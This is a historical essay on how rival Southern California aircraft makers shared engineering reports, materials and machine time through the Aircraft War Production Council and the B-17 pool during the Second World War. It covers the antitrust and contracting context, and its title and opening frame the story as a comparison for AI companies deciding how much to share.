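# The Aircraft War Production Council: how rival aircraft makers shared know-how in the Second World War, and what it suggests for AI companies

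## The aircraft makers as rivals, 1939 to 1941

Eight Southern California aircraft companies set up the Aircraft War Production Council in March 1942, a few months after the United States entered the Second World War. They used it to exchange production methods, engineering reports, scarce materials and time on one another's machines. East Coast makers formed a similar council in October 1942, a national council linked the two in April 1943, and by the end of 1945 the national council was shutting down. The members had competed for the same orders before the war and expected to do so again afterwards. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related question: how much to tell their rivals about making a system safe, or about making it more capable.

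### Orders of fifty

The American aircraft industry was still small when war broke out in Europe in September 1939, and it did most of its airframe work (building aeroplanes without their engines, propellers and installed equipment) on the Pacific coast. Boeing was in Seattle, Consolidated and Ryan were in San Diego, and Douglas, Lockheed, North American, Northrop and Vultee had plants in and around Los Angeles. In *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, Levenson (1944) counted about 59,000 workers in the country's airframe plants in January 1940 and put the West Coast's share that year at 60 per cent.

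These firms sold aircraft in small lots. Before 1939, an order for fifty counted as large, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Air Corps, the predecessor of the Army Air Forces, ordered only 435 aircraft in all of fiscal 1939, according to another chapter, *Production Planning and Organization*.

Losing one contest could set a firm back for years. Boeing's prototype for the B-17, a four-engine bomber, outflew Douglas's competing B-18, but it crashed during testing in 1935 and the Army gave the main contract to Douglas. Boeing received a contract for 13 aircraft, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and had to wait until June 1940 for a production order of more than 25. Douglas also beat Boeing in the airline market, where its DC-3 displaced Boeing's 247 in the later 1930s.

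Because orders were small, factories made parts in batches, one type at a time. Workers carried the parts to one spot on the floor, where highly skilled mechanics assembled the aeroplane, adjusting the pieces as they went. An order for fifty aeroplanes didn't justify buying the machinery of a car plant, and the customer kept changing the design, whereas a car maker could freeze a model for at least a year. Some of the hand-fitting lasted well into the war. According to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020), some B-17 parts, such as the fairings between wing and fuselage, arrived undrilled so that workers could fit them to the individual aircraft.

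Instead of relying on skilled fitters, a manufacturer can use tooling, meaning the jigs, dies, fixtures and templates that produce a particular part or aircraft. A jig holds the pieces exactly in place while someone drills or rivets them, so a worker with a few weeks' training can do a job that used to need a craftsman. Tooling costs a great deal before the first aircraft leaves the factory, and it pays for itself only over a long production run.

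### What the patent pool left out

Aircraft makers needed design know-how, which is knowledge of what to build (the shape, structure and expected performance), and process know-how, which is knowledge of how to build it. A competitor could learn a fair amount about a design by walking round a finished bomber, but it was much harder to see in what order the maker had joined the sections, or how the jig had kept a wing panel from warping.

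Patents did little to divide the airframe makers. In 1917, when the holders of the Wright and Curtiss patents were in dispute and the country had just entered the war, the government pressed the makers into pooling their aeroplane patents through a new body, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association. Each member could use the others' inventions for a set royalty, and this cross-licence was still in force in 1939.

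The patent pool did not cover manufacturing secrets. A patent is a public document, and a licence only gives permission to use what the patent describes. It does not come with shop drawings, jigs or an experienced foreman. Boeing could hold a licence under every patent Douglas owned and still not know how Douglas riveted a fuselage. If anything, the pool probably made such secrets more valuable, because once every member could pay to use the inventions, a firm's advantage lay in what it had never disclosed in a patent.

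Patents still mattered among the makers of specialised equipment. According to the chapter *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Cleveland Pneumatic Tool and Bendix held all the patents on oleo struts, the shock absorbers in landing gear, and made practically all of the struts.

### Fifty thousand aircraft

The first surge of orders came from abroad. Britain and France, trying to catch up with the German air force, ordered more than 1,500 American aircraft between the spring of 1938 and September 1939, and by September 1940 Britain's planned purchases had passed 14,000. The two governments paid premium prices and financed a good part of the factory space needed to fill their orders.

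On 16 May 1940, with German armies in France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, about as many as American makers had built since the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. No responsible officer in the War Department seems to have suggested the number to him. The Air Corps was then working on a programme of 5,500.

The output figures below come from *The Production Record*, the floor space figures from *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, and the employment figures from Levenson.

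| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft built | 2,141 | 6,086 | 19,433 |
| Heavy bombers among them | – | 61 | 313 |
| Airframe weight including spares (million lb) | – | 24.6 | 90.5 |
| Airframe floor space on 1 January (million sq ft) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| Airframe workers at the end of December | – | 134,000 | 313,000 |

Weight is a better measure of effort than the number of aircraft, which counts a trainer and a bomber equally. Output more than tripled in 1941 on both measures, and by November the industry was building aircraft at a rate of about 25,000 a year. It was still building very few heavy bombers.

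### Who carried the risk

In the summer of 1940 the aircraft makers had British orders, little capital and memories of lean years. On 28 June Congress cut the cap on profits from military aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, and the makers refused the contracts. They argued that nobody could estimate costs accurately while wages and material prices were rising, and that a short emergency would leave them with expensive factories and no orders. They also said that writing off a new plant would take sixteen to twenty years under existing tax rules.

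Buying almost stopped. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. To many people the industry seemed to be on strike, though the armed services largely sympathised with the manufacturers. In October Congress gave way, replacing the profit cap with a tax on excess profits and letting firms write off emergency plants over five years.

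The form of contract could also reduce the maker's risk. Under a fixed-price contract, a firm agrees to a price in advance, then keeps the difference if its costs are lower and bears the loss if they are higher. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the maker's allowed costs and adds a fee that does not change with those costs. Suppose the two sides expect an order to cost $10 million and agree on a fee of $600,000. The government pays $9.6 million if the work costs $9 million and $12.6 million if it costs $12 million, and the maker earns $600,000 either way. An older form set the fee as a percentage of the cost, which rewarded waste, and Congress barred it. A firm with a fixed fee risks little from unforeseen costs, but it also gains less, at least while the contract runs, from being cheaper than its rivals.

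From April 1942 the government could also reopen war contracts and recover profits it judged excessive. According to *The Production Record*, this renegotiation was one reason the Army was getting better aircraft for less money by 1945.

### Building up the competition

In 1939 officials saw three main ways to add capacity. The aircraft makers could enlarge their own plants, they could subcontract more work, or other industries, above all the car industry, could convert to making aircraft. The larger aircraft makers wanted to enlarge their own plants because they expected the other two options to create new competitors. They liked standby government factories even less.

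Subcontracting means paying another firm to make parts or whole sections. Grumman and Brewster, two of the smaller makers, took it up as early as 1939, but the larger firms held back for fear of building up future rivals, according to *The Production Record*. The fear makes sense because subcontracting passes on process know-how. To subcontract a wing, a maker has to hand over drawings, tolerances and often tooling, and someone has to teach the subcontractor's workers to do the job. Those workers can then build wings for other makers too. Briggs, a Detroit firm from the car industry, is a mild example. It was making fuel-tank doors for Boeing and wings for both Douglas and Vought-Sikorsky, according to the label on a photograph in Detroit Public Library's *Workers assembling Boeing B-17 Flying Fortress gas tank doors, Briggs Manufacturing Company*.

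This account of the motive calls for some caution because it is largely the Air Corps' view of its suppliers. The chapter's sources here are a 1939 memorandum by General Henry Arnold, chief of the Air Corps, and the minutes of an Air Corps staff meeting. The suppliers also had other complaints about subcontracting. Some found that it made as much work for their managers as it saved, with more schedules to match and more design changes to pass along. Many of the small firms that might have taken the work preferred, in 1940 and well into 1941, to keep making civilian goods.

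Early in 1940 Hamilton Standard told an Air Corps representative that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers. The airframe makers also opposed giving car companies "educational orders", which were small contracts meant to teach a firm how to make an unfamiliar weapon before a war began. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the War Department went along with the airframe makers until 1940. Among the engine makers, Pratt & Whitney licensed car companies to build its designs, while Wright preferred to open branch plants under its own control.

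Official pressure to subcontract began in earnest in 1940, when the volume of orders first seemed to justify it. In December the Materiel Division, the Air Corps' buying organisation, set up an office to find spare capacity and tell the large makers where it was. At the end of the year Robert Lovett, then special assistant to the Secretary of War, argued that the government should force the large makers to subcontract if they would not do so voluntarily, so long as quality did not suffer. It is hard to say how much the pressure achieved by itself. The volume of orders overcame most of the makers' reluctance, and by January 1942 some firms were subcontracting as much as half of their work.

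### Three companies, one bomber

Subcontracting kept the prime maker in charge. Heavy bomber production was more awkward because one maker had to teach its competitors to build its own best product.

The four-engine B-24 was very large for the industry, whose biggest normal product until then had been twin-engine aircraft, according to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the business. In the autumn of 1940 the Air Corps decided that Consolidated could not build enough B-24s alone, so it formed a pool with Ford and Douglas. Ford was to make 100 kits of parts a month at a new plant at Willow Run, Michigan, and Consolidated and Douglas were to assemble 50 aircraft each from the kits and other components. Douglas was reluctant at first.

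On 4 May 1941 a directive to the Secretary of War raised the target for heavy bombers to 500 a month. American factories built 313 in all of 1941. To get more B-17s, the Air Corps and the Office of Production Management, the civilian agency that then ran defence production, organised a second pool. Vega, Lockheed's subsidiary at Burbank, agreed to build the B-17 under licence from Boeing, as did Douglas, which had beaten the B-17 for an Army order six years earlier.

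The Auckland Star's *Pooling Scheme* (1941), a dispatch from San Francisco dated 30 June, described the plan as "said to be unprecedented". That was not quite true, because the B-24 pool was already under way. But in the B-24 scheme as first planned, Ford supplied kits for others to assemble, whereas here three aircraft companies on the same coast would each build the complete bomber, identical down to interchangeable parts. According to the dispatch, the firms acted at the War Department's request, which also mattered legally because rivals who agree on production among themselves can violate the antitrust acts.

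Boeing shared both design and production know-how. The auction house RR Auction mentions blueprints and example aircraft in its catalogue entry for a Douglas production drawing. Roger Freeman, a historian of the American bomber force, wrote that Boeing supplied "design and production plans", according to a passage quoted by a forum member (Hoggardhigh, in *A couple more B-17 questions*). Blueprints alone would have conveyed the design. Production plans also cover the order of the work and the tooling for each stage, and engineers can check anything unclear in the documents against a finished aircraft.

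Douglas also sent people to Boeing. A trade-association photograph in Detroit Public Library's *Boeing B-29 Flying Fortresses and Douglas Boston attack bombers* (the title says B-29, but the label shows that the bomber is the B-17) shows Douglas engineers and production experts studying one in Seattle before their own line opened at Long Beach. A companion picture shows Boeing's plant building Douglas Boston attack bombers for Britain, so the sharing went both ways. The caption also claims that pooling was "saving months of precious time", but it gives no figure, and it came from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which was speaking for its own members.

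A joint committee, known as BDV from the initials of the three firms, ran the arrangement. According to RR Auction's sales description, which gives little detail, Boeing coordinated production with the other two firms through the committee, which provided the example aircraft and the blueprints. The documents in the lot give a better idea of the detail involved. They include an exploded view that breaks the B-17F into 134 listed parts, and a Douglas-era schedule, in its third issue by June 1942, that charts the assemblies and installations for a single aircraft, the 41st.

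The B-17's design kept changing, according to General Aviation News, so one delivery of blueprints would not have been enough. Each change at Seattle had to reach two other factories, along with any tooling changes it required, or the three lines would have begun building different aircraft.

Freeman found that the airframes and equipment still came to differ in several respects. Douglas strengthened the middle sections of the wing, around the engine housings, which added about 450 lb to the empty weight, and Vega used the same wing section as Douglas. The two licensees may have been exchanging solutions with each other as well as taking them from Boeing, though the Army could equally have ordered the change.

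Sharing drawings did not solve the shortage of machine tools, which held back B-17 production at both Vega and Boeing in 1942. The Air Corps had already blamed late deliveries of an earlier model on a lack of aluminium tubes and forgings.

The start was also slow. According to Aero Vintage Books, Vega's first B-17s date from August 1942, more than a year after the announcement, and Vega and Douglas did not reach an average of about 100 a month each until the summer of 1943. In the wartime programme, a new assembly plant took 31 months on average to reach full operation, and an existing plant took 28 months to change over to a different aircraft. Vega and Douglas took about two years, somewhat less than either average, though 100 a month may not have been full operation. The averages don't show whether the difference came from Boeing's know-how or from the priority given to heavy bombers.

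Boeing built 6,981 B-17s and its two partners built 5,745, about 45 per cent of the total, according to Boeing's *B-17 Flying Fortress Factory Production Layout*. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* calls the three companies "one of the most effective production teams of the war". That is the customer's judgement, and it comes without a comparison with what Boeing might have built alone with the same money and machines.

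The pool covered one bomber. It did not include Douglas's transports or Lockheed's P-38 fighter, or anything that only Douglas or Lockheed knew about building them.

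## How the council was formed in 1942, and how voluntary it was

In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, eight companies in Southern California went further than the B-17 pool and formed the Aircraft War Production Council, Inc., a corporation for sharing know-how whatever aircraft they were building. The founders were Consolidated, Douglas, Lockheed, North American, Northrop, Ryan, Vega and Vultee.

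Most of the detail about the council's first year comes from its own entry in *The Aircraft Year Book*, an industry annual that printed reports aviation organisations submitted about themselves. The entry is therefore a good source on names and structure but a weaker one on motives.

### How many rivals there were

Lockheed owned Vega, so the council's eight members had at most seven owners. That fell to at most six when Consolidated and Vultee merged, which Mason B. Webb, writing for the Warfare History Network, dates to 1943.

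The council's six members included four of the country's five biggest aircraft builders and two small firms. Karl Harr, who headed the industry's trade association in the 1960s, ranked the fourteen main makers of combat aircraft and large transports by the weight of airframe they built from 1940 to 1944. In his *Industry and World War II* (1965), Douglas came first with 15.3 per cent, Consolidated-Vultee second with 14.6 per cent, North American fourth and Lockheed fifth. These figures include plants far from California, such as Douglas's in Oklahoma and Illinois. Northrop and Ryan were not on the list, and Harr put them among the firms that built smaller numbers of their own designs or worked as subcontractors.

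The missing company was Boeing, third on Harr's list with 11.3 per cent. The simplest explanation is that the founders were all in Southern California, far from Seattle. It is unclear when, or even whether, Boeing joined the West Coast council. The Year Book entry, written about a year after the founding, names only the original eight members. By mid-1944, however, Boeing was doing plastics research for the other companies, and the trade association could claim that the regional councils represented virtually the whole industry.

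### A board of executives

The council was a non-profit corporation, so it could hire staff and keep accounts but not pay out earnings to its members. The companies remained separate, and each kept building its own aircraft.

Senior officers of the member companies served as directors and met once a month. Below them were ten committees of important men from the companies who had authority to act, so a committee could usually settle a matter without waiting for the board. Questions of policy went to the directors. A staff under John C. Lee, the general manager, supported the committees. By early 1943 the committees and their subcommittees were holding about 25 meetings a month, and officials from the armed services and other agencies regularly attended several of them.

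The entry mentions no seat on the board for the government or a trade union, and describes no power to make a member hand over a report or lend a machine. The directors ran the companies that owned the know-how, so on this description the council could share only what they were willing to release.

### The makers' own story

In the industry's account, the executives chose to cooperate. TIME reported in 1943 that Donald Douglas, Robert Gross of Lockheed and other West Coast manufacturers had agreed a year earlier to pool their companies' know-how.

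In mid-1944 the trade association, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America, gave a fuller version in *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*. It described the council as the industry's "answer to the urgent need for a single agency" that could handle all its war problems. The Chamber wrote that the manufacturers had come to believe they could do more as a coordinated team than as individuals. It added, "Competition and secret processes are out for the duration".

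The Chamber wrote the brief, though, to persuade the government to let aircraft companies keep more of their 1943 profits. It complained that Grumman had retained only 2.4 per cent of its 1942 sales after taxes and renegotiation, while General Motors had retained 8.3 per cent. The makers would get more credit for cooperating if they had volunteered, so the Chamber had a reason to leave out any prompting from Washington.

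Still, the companies probably did need a single agency. Before the war, a manufacturer with one small contract dealt with one government manager, who usually knew the company. During the war, Harr wrote, its executives might have to meet in a single week with several departments of the Army Air Forces, the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, the War Production Board and two labour boards. Eight companies in the same region were separately having much the same conversations. In February 1943 the council opened a Washington office so that one message could reach the right people in every member company.

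The council's own list of its first-year achievements fits this motive too. It begins with an arrangement with the manpower authorities to keep the draft from pulling workers out of the plants in a disorderly way, and the exchange of technical reports comes sixth. The council represented its members to the government as well as helping them share know-how, so a company could have had good reasons to join even if it cared little about the other members' reports.

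### What Washington could press with

The makers were under great pressure to produce. In June 1940, at the urging of William Knudsen, the former General Motors president then overseeing defence production, the Army estimated that it might need aircraft at a rate of 36,000 a year by 1 April 1942, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt demanded 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943. Robert Lovett, the Assistant Secretary of War for Air, had trouble believing the 1943 figure, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare.

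The industry built 47,873 military aircraft in 1942 and 85,946 in 1943, by the Chamber's count, or about 80 and 69 per cent respectively of what Roosevelt had asked for. Harr wrote that monthly output began to exceed government schedules in 1943, so those schedules must have been well below Roosevelt's targets.

The production targets explain why executives would have looked for any help they could get, but not why that help took the form of sharing. A company that was behind schedule could just as well have hoarded its aluminium and kept its best engineers at its own plants.

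The government also had financial power over the makers. According to Harr, banks would not pay for new factories until the companies had firm contracts, and by the middle of 1941 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, was financing them. The Defense Plant Corporation built and equipped several assembly plants, including new inland ones for Douglas, and leased them to the manufacturers but kept ownership. The government was therefore both customer and landlord for much of the business of a company like Douglas.

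Washington could also issue orders. In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board and transferred the powers of the Office of Production Management to the board's chairman, as the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management* (1946) records. The board could decide who received scarce materials. Officials often preferred to try informal cooperation before turning to rigid regulations, but an executive who received a request from Washington knew that an order could follow.

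Still, the makers had some bargaining power. They had refused contracts under the 1940 profit cap, which showed that the government needed its suppliers badly enough to bargain, though refusing would have been harder after Pearl Harbor.

Congress was a further source of pressure. A Senate committee under Harry Truman had been investigating defence contracts since the spring of 1941. The Truman Library's finding aid for the national council's files lists a folder labelled "Truman Committee", which shows that the aircraft makers took some interest in the committee. But the folder is not evidence that the committee played any part in the founding, which happened a year before the national council's files begin.

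### Reuther's rival plan

Some people wanted much more than voluntary exchange. The best known was Walter Reuther, who directed the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers. In December 1940 his union's plan to build 500 aircraft a day in car factories went to the President.

Reuther wanted to pool factories under public direction. Under his plan, Roosevelt would appoint an aviation production board of nine members, three each from government, management and labour, and give it full authority to organise the mass production of aircraft across the car and car-parts industries. Skilled men from the motor and body plants would form the core of the assembly staffs and keep their seniority. Labour asked for a voice in policy and administration.

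On 31 March 1942, the month the California companies founded their council, Reuther debated the plan with Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Motors, at a press conference. According to the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), Wilson called it a publicity scheme and a "guns and butter" plan rather than a plan to convert the car industry. He said that Reuther had overstated the spare capacity and had never specified which aircraft he meant to build, although the services needed 35 to 40 types. He added that very few of the heavy presses that stamped car bodies would work for wings and fuselages.

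Wilson also attacked the board. He argued that nobody could say which of the nine men would be responsible for a decision, and that they would become a "debating society" looking for excuses. He said the industry had already organised itself. Its Automotive Committee for Air Defense dated from the autumn of 1940, before Reuther published his plan, and Ford's bomber plant was close to quantity production. Wilson was defending his own company's control of its factories, but his point about the presses was practical and engineers could check it.

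The council and Reuther's board differed mainly in who would be in charge. Both involved competitors using one another's capacity, but the council left every decision with the companies' own executives and gave labour no part in them. No document shows that the aircraft makers organised themselves partly to head off something like Reuther's plan, which concerned car plants and was fifteen months old when the council began. They did have reason to worry about Detroit. According to TIME's *Aircraft Big Bill Speaks*, they had feared in 1940 that the government would move their industry there, until Knudsen reassured them. The car makers' Automotive Council for War Production, which dated from the end of 1941, seems a more likely influence, if only as an example to copy.

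### Antitrust cover

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was suspicious of businessmen's committees, and in 1941 many manufacturers who wanted to cooperate with defence officials were afraid of him, according to TIME. Between April 1941 and June 1942, the government developed antitrust cover, an official assurance or statute that shields approved cooperation from prosecution, in several steps.

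Attorney General Robert Jackson gave the first assurance on 29 April 1941, in identical letters to the Office of Production Management and the price-control office. Fowler Hamilton, who headed the Antitrust Division's national defence section, explained the procedure a year later. According to Hamilton, in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*, it worked like this:

1. A government agency asked an industry to form a committee.
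2. The committee collected information and made recommendations. It could not set policy for the industry or press any company to comply.
3. If the agency wanted the companies to do something, it cleared the general plan with the Justice Department.
4. The agency itself then sent each request to the companies in writing, with its general counsel's approval.

Jackson promised not to prosecute companies for what they did in good faith at such a request. He kept the right to ask a court to stop any practice that harmed the public interest if the companies continued it after a warning. Aircraft companies were among the early users of this arrangement, since Hamilton's list of matters settled this way includes their cross-licensing of certain patents.

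In October 1941 Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, extended the assurance to discussions about pooling facilities and experience. The Office of Production Management had to request the discussions in writing, the companies had to submit any plan to the Justice Department, and they could act only within a plan that the government had approved. This was the closest precedent for the council. However, Biddle was mostly dealing with associations of small manufacturers, such as San Francisco Defense Works, that, unlike Douglas, could not win a large contract alone.

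On 20 March 1942 the Justice, War and Navy Departments agreed to postpone antitrust cases that would seriously interfere with the war. If the Attorney General disagreed with the Secretary of War or the Navy about a case, he had to defer to the Secretary, though he could appeal to the President. The agreement offered limited reassurance about prosecution after the war, because it did not cover fraud, exonerated nobody, and committed the departments to asking Congress for more time to bring the postponed cases.

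Congress did not provide statutory immunity from the antitrust laws until 11 June 1942, about three months after the council was founded. It did so in section 12 of Public Law 603, an act mainly about small business. After consulting the Attorney General, the chairman of the War Production Board could now certify that something a company did at the chairman's written request, or with his written approval, was necessary to the war. Nobody could then prosecute or sue the company for it under those laws. The chairman could withdraw a certificate, but the withdrawal applied only to future acts. The Attorney General had to publish every certificate in the Federal Register and report to Congress at least every 120 days.

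Because the statute included the word "approval," companies could bring their own plan to the chairman and obtain immunity if he agreed to it. Under the 1941 letters, officials had to ask first.

The council's way of working does not fit the earlier procedure well. Under that procedure, as Hamilton described it, the War Production Board called every committee meeting, its representative presided, and it kept complete minutes. Industry representatives could meet without an official only to prepare information or advice that the War Production Board had requested. The California executives ran their own board, and officials attended only some of the 25 or so committee meetings a month. When the services wanted a substitute material tested, the council also decided which company should test it, whereas Jackson had wanted the agencies to send such requests directly to the companies.

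The founders may have had some other approval, perhaps from the Army or Navy, which were also using the procedure, or they may have thought the risk was small. Most of the cases Hamilton listed concerned companies conspiring to restrict output or raise prices, and swapping riveting methods to build more bombers was very different. One committee's attempt to even out work among subcontractors was somewhat closer to allocating orders, which Jackson had specifically required agencies to clear.

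It is unclear whether the council later held a certificate under the 1942 act. Neither its Year Book entry nor the Chamber's account of the councils mentions one. The law required certificates to be published, so the Federal Register should show whether the council had one.

### Whether an official asked for it

Whether an official asked the companies to cooperate also matters because of the antitrust rules. If the founders relied on the assurances of 1941, an official must have made the request in writing. If nobody asked, the council was more clearly the companies' own idea, but they started it with less legal protection.

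No letter or order asking for the council to be formed has surfaced. The industry's accounts mention none, but that proves little because the makers wanted credit for volunteering. By contrast, the press reported the War Department's request for the B-17 pool at the time. The most promising place to look is the Truman Library, where the national council's files include folders on the West Coast council's board meetings and correspondence with Lee, and one on Robert Patterson of the War Department.

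The timing on the East Coast is better evidence. Martin, Bell, Curtiss-Wright and Republic had the same customer, presidential targets and War Production Board oversight as the Californian companies, but they and their neighbours did not form a council until October 1942. If the government had wanted councils everywhere in March, it could have pushed for both at once. The seven-month gap suggests that the Californians probably did take the initiative, perhaps with informal encouragement, and that aircraft makers could go without a council for some time and still keep their contracts.

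## How reports, materials and machine time were exchanged

Before the eight members could share much, each had to find out what the others had. An engineer at Lockheed did not know which alloys Douglas had tested, and a foreman with a broken press did not know which rival had an idle one. During its first year the council set up ways for them to find out and worked out how one company would pay another for help.

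The council's own entry in *The Aircraft Year Book* gives the fullest account of these arrangements, and the profits brief by the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America has the more vivid stories. Both are more reliable on procedures than on results, because many people in the companies and the armed services had seen the procedures in use, but hardly anyone could have checked whether a borrowed machine had kept a delivery on schedule.

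### Ten committees

The council grouped its ten committees into two divisions, production and manpower. A third division, for information exchange, had no committees listed under it. Its staff passed information between the committees, the companies, the government and other industries. The table follows the Year Book entry.

| Division | Committee | Main business in the first year |
|---|---|---|
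| Production | Production | Factory methods, tooling, plant layout, emergency work on one another's machines |
| Production | Engineering and standards | Technical reports, tests of materials |
| Production | Materiel | Exchanges of scarce material, government material controls |
| Production | Subcontracting and outside production | Workloads of subcontractors, parts and large sections built outside the main plants |
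| Production | Spare parts | Spares built alongside the aircraft, warehouses run for the services |
| Production | Accounting | Payment for exchanges, tax and other government rulings |
| Manpower | Industrial and public relations | Recruitment, the draft, absenteeism, safety, child care |
| Manpower | Industrial training | Training films, courses for workers and supervisors |
| Manpower | Transportation and housing | Fuel rationing, public transport, homes for workers |
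| Manpower | Plant defence | Plant police, fire services, air-raid precautions |

Committees and subcommittees normally met once a month. The council reported about 25 meetings a month. Its ten committees would account for only ten of these, so the other fifteen or so must have been subcommittee meetings and special sessions.

Monthly meetings were enough for comparing plant layouts, but a factory with a broken press needed help sooner. In an emergency, the members relied on lists and procedures they had agreed on beforehand, and on the committee members' authority to act.

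Several committees dealt with matters on which companies could help each other without giving away anything of commercial value, and these took up a good part of the council's attention. The eight companies hired from the same labour market, and their workers shared the same crowded roads and housing. The transport committee found a way to handle fuel rationing inside the plants, so that employees did not lose working time collecting their ration cards. The plant defence committee managed the change when the plants' police became auxiliaries of the military police.

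### From one company's files to another's engineers

Aircraft engineers wrote up their experiments in reports, which might give the load at which a riveted joint failed or how sharply a worker could bend a sheet of alloy before it cracked. According to the council, only the company that ran the experiment would normally have had the report.

Suppose that a Lockheed engineer had written one on bending a new alloy, and that an engineer at Vultee was about to run the same experiment. The exchange worked roughly like this:

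1. Lockheed's report went onto an index card, along with all its other reports, for the other members to consult.
2. The Pacific Aeronautical Library ran the card index for the council, whose own staff supervised it.
3. The Vultee engineer, or someone acting for him, found the card and learned that Lockheed had already done the work.
4. Vultee obtained the report, and the engineering committee counted one more exchange.

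The council left the last step vague. Vultee may have asked the library, the committee or Lockheed itself, and it is unclear whether Lockheed could refuse.

The Pacific Aeronautical Library in Los Angeles belonged to the Institute of the Aeronautical Sciences, a scientific society. Harsaghy's *Roads to Aeronautical Research* (1955) described it as an independent operation that supplied the West Coast companies' technical libraries with the information they needed from day to day. It seems to have had a similar role by the end of the war. In March 1945 Special Libraries (1945), a journal for librarians in business and research, printed an article by Johanna Allerding about the library "as a Regional Library in Technology".

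A library was a sensible choice to keep the index because it built no aircraft and could not profit from a list of its neighbours' research. It still had ties to the industry, though. According to Harsaghy, the Institute got its funding directly from the aircraft industry, at least by the 1950s.

The cards listing a member's reports showed its rivals what it had chosen to study, which could reveal its plans before they read any of the reports. A run of titles about pressurised cabins, for example, would have strongly suggested that the company was planning a high-altitude aircraft.

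By the council's count, the engineering committee exchanged 1,734 normally confidential reports in less than a year, including 407 in January 1943 and 403 in February. If the total runs to the end of February, the committee exchanged the other 924 over the previous ten months, or about 90 a month. The exchange therefore either started late or grew quickly, as one would expect if the index took time to build.

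It is also unclear how the council counted exchanges. If Douglas sent the same report to seven companies, the committee might have recorded one exchange or seven. If every exchange was a different report, 400 a month meant about 50 from each member. That is believable if companies were sharing years of old files, but it would be a lot of new research. The count also doesn't show how many of the reports engineers read or used.

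Even so, the number is large compared with the patent pool's. The members of the Manufacturers Aircraft Association acquired 95 aeroplane patents in 1942, according to the association's entry in the same volume of *The Aircraft Year Book*, and had brought 1,293 into the pool in the 25 years since 1917. Reports and patents are not equivalent, since a report doesn't require an invention and may need only an afternoon of testing. But engineers could also learn from reports of failed experiments, which patents don't cover.

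Swapping reports one at a time could leave an engineer with several partial accounts of the same subject, perhaps with conflicting results. So on seven occasions the committee compiled everything the members knew about a subject into a master report with joint conclusions, which went to the engineers at every company. The council did not name the seven subjects.

Writing a master report took much more work than lending a report from the files. People from rival companies had to compare the conditions of different tests, decide which figures to trust and agree on a conclusion. Engineers were so scarce that the committee planned to spend much of 1943 training more. The shortage may be why the committee produced only seven master reports while exchanging 1,734 ordinary ones.

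### One laboratory for eight companies

The engineering committee also tried to stop members from running the same experiment at the same time. Members had many experiments to run, because officials kept looking for substitutes for scarce materials. In 1942, for example, the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote aircraft specifications for alternative steels that a War Production Board committee had recommended.

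When the War Production Board or the armed services wanted a substitute tested, the engineering committee gave the job to the member with the best equipment for it. The committee did the same with new products and services that suppliers offered the industry. If a test took one laboratory two weeks, the eight companies together spent two weeks of laboratory time on it instead of sixteen.

This saved engineers' time, but it meant companies no longer got a second opinion. If one laboratory made a mistake, eight companies could build it into their aircraft. Suppliers also faced a greater risk, because a single bad result could now put off eight customers. The council did not mention either problem.

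The companies also shared research projects larger than a single test. According to the Chamber, Boeing had already begun a project on plastics, so it took on the work for all the companies. That freed "several dozen highly trained technical men" at the other companies for other jobs. The arrangement added little to Boeing's work, and it gave Boeing's engineers experience that the others could only read about.

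Douglas shared something more valuable, its research on the aerodynamics of wings, fuselages and tails. This had taken years and, by the Chamber's account, millions of dollars. Such research gives the lift and drag of different shapes, so a designer who has the results can skip many of the tests. It was design know-how, whereas most of what the council described concerned materials and factory methods. It was also useful well beyond the war, because a shape that reduces drag on a bomber can do the same on an airliner, and Douglas had been winning the airliner market.

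Douglas supplied the data free, but only to a company that needed it to build a specific warplane for the United Nations, as the Allies called themselves, and only while the war lasted. A rival could not ask for it to start work on a post-war transport. These terms would have been hard to enforce, because an engineer who had used the figures on a bomber would still know them after the war.

The Chamber named no company that asked for the data and no aircraft that benefited from it, so its account is good evidence that Douglas offered the data but not that anyone accepted. It also wrote that pooling allowed technical brains to go "several times as far". That can be true only of research that several companies would otherwise have done separately, and the Chamber gave no estimate of how much of their research overlapped.

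### Borrowing a press

The production committee compared inspection methods, tooling, plant layouts and the use of machines, and it answered questions from outside. At the request of a War Production Board committee on metals, for example, it analysed how aircraft makers formed aluminium alloys, which would have required members to describe their own methods to one another. The council listed production shortcuts discovered by specialists from the member companies among its main achievements, but it gave no example of one.

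When a large machine breaks, a factory may have to stop making a part, and the assembly line soon stops too, even if every other machine is working. The council's members therefore exchanged lists of their machines. When one broke, its owner could look up who had another like it and arrange for that company to do the work, often at short notice.

A company that helped another charged only what the job had cost it, with no profit. Someone still had to decide whether to include items such as a share of the rent or wear on the machine. The accounting committee worked on the financial side of the exchanges and tried to align the members' accounting procedures, which would have made such bills easier to agree on. A company billed for help could pass the charge on to the government if it had a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract and the Army or Navy auditors accepted the bill.

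In the Chamber's best example, a hydro press, a hydraulic press that forms sheet metal over a die, broke down at Consolidated in San Diego while it was making parts for wing ribs. Someone made a long-distance call and learned that a Douglas plant did not use its press at night. Consolidated sent its own crew there with a fleet of trucks carrying its dies and metal, and by daybreak the finished parts were on their way back to San Diego.

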